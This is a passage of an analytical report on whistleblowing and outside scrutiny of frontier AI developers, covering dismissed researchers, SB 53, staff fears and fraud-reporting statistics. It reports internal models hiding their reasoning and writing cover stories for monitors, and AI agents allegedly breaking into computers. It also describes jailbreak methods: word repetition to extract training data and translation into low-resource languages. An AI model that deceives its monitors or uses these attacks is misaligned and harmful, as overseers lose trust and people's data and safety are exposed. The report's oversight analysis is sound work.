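Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. The three wrote in a public letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material.

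OpenAI answered that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared.

METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Some of that detail may have come from conversations like Korbak's. SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee in his position would probably have to rely on a different law for protection.

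The three researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, *r* has fallen, and silence from OpenAI's safety staff is less reassuring now than it was in September, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Fears about unreleased models

Some insiders continued to talk, but anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates had spoken to her.

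According to these sources, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning altogether, or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

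OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The public already knew that stronger internal models existed, because Anthropic had publicised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used one of them. Mills added an account of how the models behaved in tests, and evidence that the worry extended well beyond the people who had resigned. More than two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same story. But the quoted claims do not identify a particular model, test or date, so outsiders cannot check them, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 1,000.

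If any of this behaviour qualified as a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company had to report it confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state may or may not have known about it before Axios's readers did. SB 53 did not protect the employees' disclosures to Axios.

### Facts that outside researchers found

Outsiders without special access have produced findings that are easier to check. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT began to reject such requests. The team was independent of OpenAI, but some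 members worked for a competitor, Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 warned in 2023 that the company had not robustly tested its safeguards in languages other than English. Yong, Menghini and Bach, outside researchers at Brown University, measured the consequences in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English.

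In a more recent example, Merken and Scarcella reported in September 2026 that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers identified further incidents that allegedly involved AI agents linked to the company. It is not settled whether the agents were OpenAI's. But an agent that breaks into someone else's computer can leave traces there, so outsiders may find evidence without the developer's help.

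### Facts, opinions and legal protection

The table also includes OpenAI's exit agreements and METR's assessment of Anthropic. "None apparent" means that nothing public suggests a whistleblower law or safe harbour made a difference.

| Case | Company had disclosed | What came out | Kind of information | Legal protection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Nothing about the terms | The terms themselves | Fact | None apparent for the leak; securities law for the later complaint | OpenAI dropped the terms |
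| Coxon, 2026 | Risk reports and general warnings | His judgement; Hubinger's reply | Mostly opinion | None apparent | Wide attention |
| Robinson, 2026 | Safety reports; the Hugging Face incident | Criticism of speed and culture | Mostly opinion | None apparent | Nothing clearly due to him |
| Three dismissed researchers, 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | What they shared is not public | Unknown | METR is not a listed recipient | They lost their jobs |
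| Axios report, 2026 | That stronger models existed | Trouble controlling them; staff fears | Both | None apparent | Replies from both companies |
| METR's assessment, 2026 | Research speed-up below a factor of 2 | Progress about twice as fast | Estimate from internal data | Contract only | Anthropic said it had met its threshold; the cause is unclear |
| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Not this flaw | Passages the model had memorised | Fact | None apparent | ChatGPT rejected the requests |
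| GPT-4 in other languages, 2023 | That testing was incomplete | A measured failure rate | Fact | None apparent | Unclear |
| Further agent incidents, 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | More alleged break-ins | Disputed facts | None apparent | Unclear |

Outside testers mostly supplied facts, while the insiders who gave their names mostly supplied opinions. This difference probably reflects what each group could safely publish more than what each knew. Someone leaving a company can state an opinion about its culture without revealing anything confidential, but disclosing an unpublished test result is much riskier. Resignations are therefore a poor substitute for protected reports, even when 100 million people read about them.

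Insiders sometimes reveal specific facts, but it can take a long time. In late 2023, OpenAI's board knew of a breach of protocol involving the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed launches. An Atlantic article described the breach about a year and a half later, in 2025, drawing on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises the article.

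The opinions still have some value, because when people who have seen the internal evidence are much more worried than outsiders, that is a reason to ask what they have seen. But nobody can substantiate a feeling that a company is moving too fast the way they could substantiate a claim that it skipped a test.

The clearest use of a legally protected route in this record is the 2024 complaint to the SEC. It relied on securities law that is older than any AI statute, and it concerned employment contracts, not the behaviour of a model. There is no public sign that any of these disclosures went through the channels SB 53 created. This is weak evidence that the law has failed, because only 11 months have passed, employee reports are exempt from public-records requests, and a record of public cases will always over-represent people who resigned or leaked.

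### How much tips uncover elsewhere

The figure that supporters of whistleblowing quote most often comes from *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a study of 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, more than three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent about half of the tips, and about a third came from outside the organization, from customers and suppliers.

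Many of these cases involve someone stealing from their employer, who usually wants to know about it. A developer that hides a dangerous test result is more like a company deceiving its investors, so the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales is a better guide. In that study, employees exposed only about 17% of cases.

Both percentages count only the wrongdoing that came to light, so neither is an estimate of *r*. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. It compares how much fraud emerged at former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with how much emerged at other companies. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely.

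If employees expose 17% of that third, they publicly expose about 6% of all such fraud. This estimate is very rough because the two studies define fraud differently, and it leaves out any fraud that a company quietly stopped after an internal warning. But it suggests that the 10% in the illustration is not especially pessimistic, and that 70% would be unusually high.

It is hard to know whether AI developers would do better or worse. An accountant can compare the books with a rule, while an AI researcher may be worried about a lawful test that has not yet gone wrong. That probably makes reports rarer and harder to confirm. But many people took these jobs because they cared about safety, and events in autumn 2026 suggest that some of them are unusually willing to speak.

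Aviation may be a closer comparison, because pilots report hazards as well as violations. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, and the yearly number rose for decades while airline travel became much safer. But crews often report the same few kinds of mistake, which analysts can compare across thousands of flights. There are far fewer frontier developers, and their problems are less alike.

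Speed is also a concern. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases, and in those where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A developer may replace its model several times in that period.

### What to measure

Five measures would show much more than a yearly total, especially if every developer used the same definitions:

- **Reports received.** Publish the number for each route, along with how many people were entitled to use it. Ten reports from a safety team of 40 mean something different from ten reports from 4,000 employees.
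- **Share substantiated.** Among completed investigations, this estimates the chance of a problem after a report. A share close to 100% may be a bad sign, because it can mean that people speak only when they already have proof.
- **Corrections to company documents.** Count each time a developer amends a system card, safety framework or risk report because of an insider or outside tester. This comes closest to measuring what the public gains, but only if companies say what prompted the change.
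- **Time to publication.** Measure from the day someone first knew of the problem to the day the public could read about it. Nasr and colleagues needed about three months after telling OpenAI.
- **Suspensions reversed.** Record what share of self-described researchers got their accounts back, and how quickly. A low share could mean that most of them were impostors or that the appeals process is poor, so an outsider should review a sample.

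The number of reports received is the easiest of these measures to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose one developer has five serious problems in a year, each with a 10% chance of being reported, and another has a single problem with a 50% chance. Both will average half a report a year. The first will receive none in 59% of years and the second in 50%, so a year with no reports barely helps to distinguish the more dangerous company from the safer one.

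An anonymous survey by an outside body could help show how often employees report the safety problems they see. If 40 of 400 employees said they had seen a serious problem and 12 of those 40 had reported it, the reporting rate would be 30%. Zero reports would be reassuring if hardly anyone had seen a problem, but alarming if 40 people had seen one and kept quiet. Frightened employees may not trust the survey either, so the true number of problems could be higher than the survey suggests.

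Investigators can also use the logic of the Arthur Andersen study. When a serious problem comes to light by some other route, they can ask whether staff already knew about it and whether anyone had reported it. If embedded evaluators found ten problems and staff had already reported three, *r* would be about 30%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. Several developers would have to pool their results to narrow that range. For the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator could ask whether anyone at OpenAI had warned that the test environment was weak, whom they told, and what happened to the warning.
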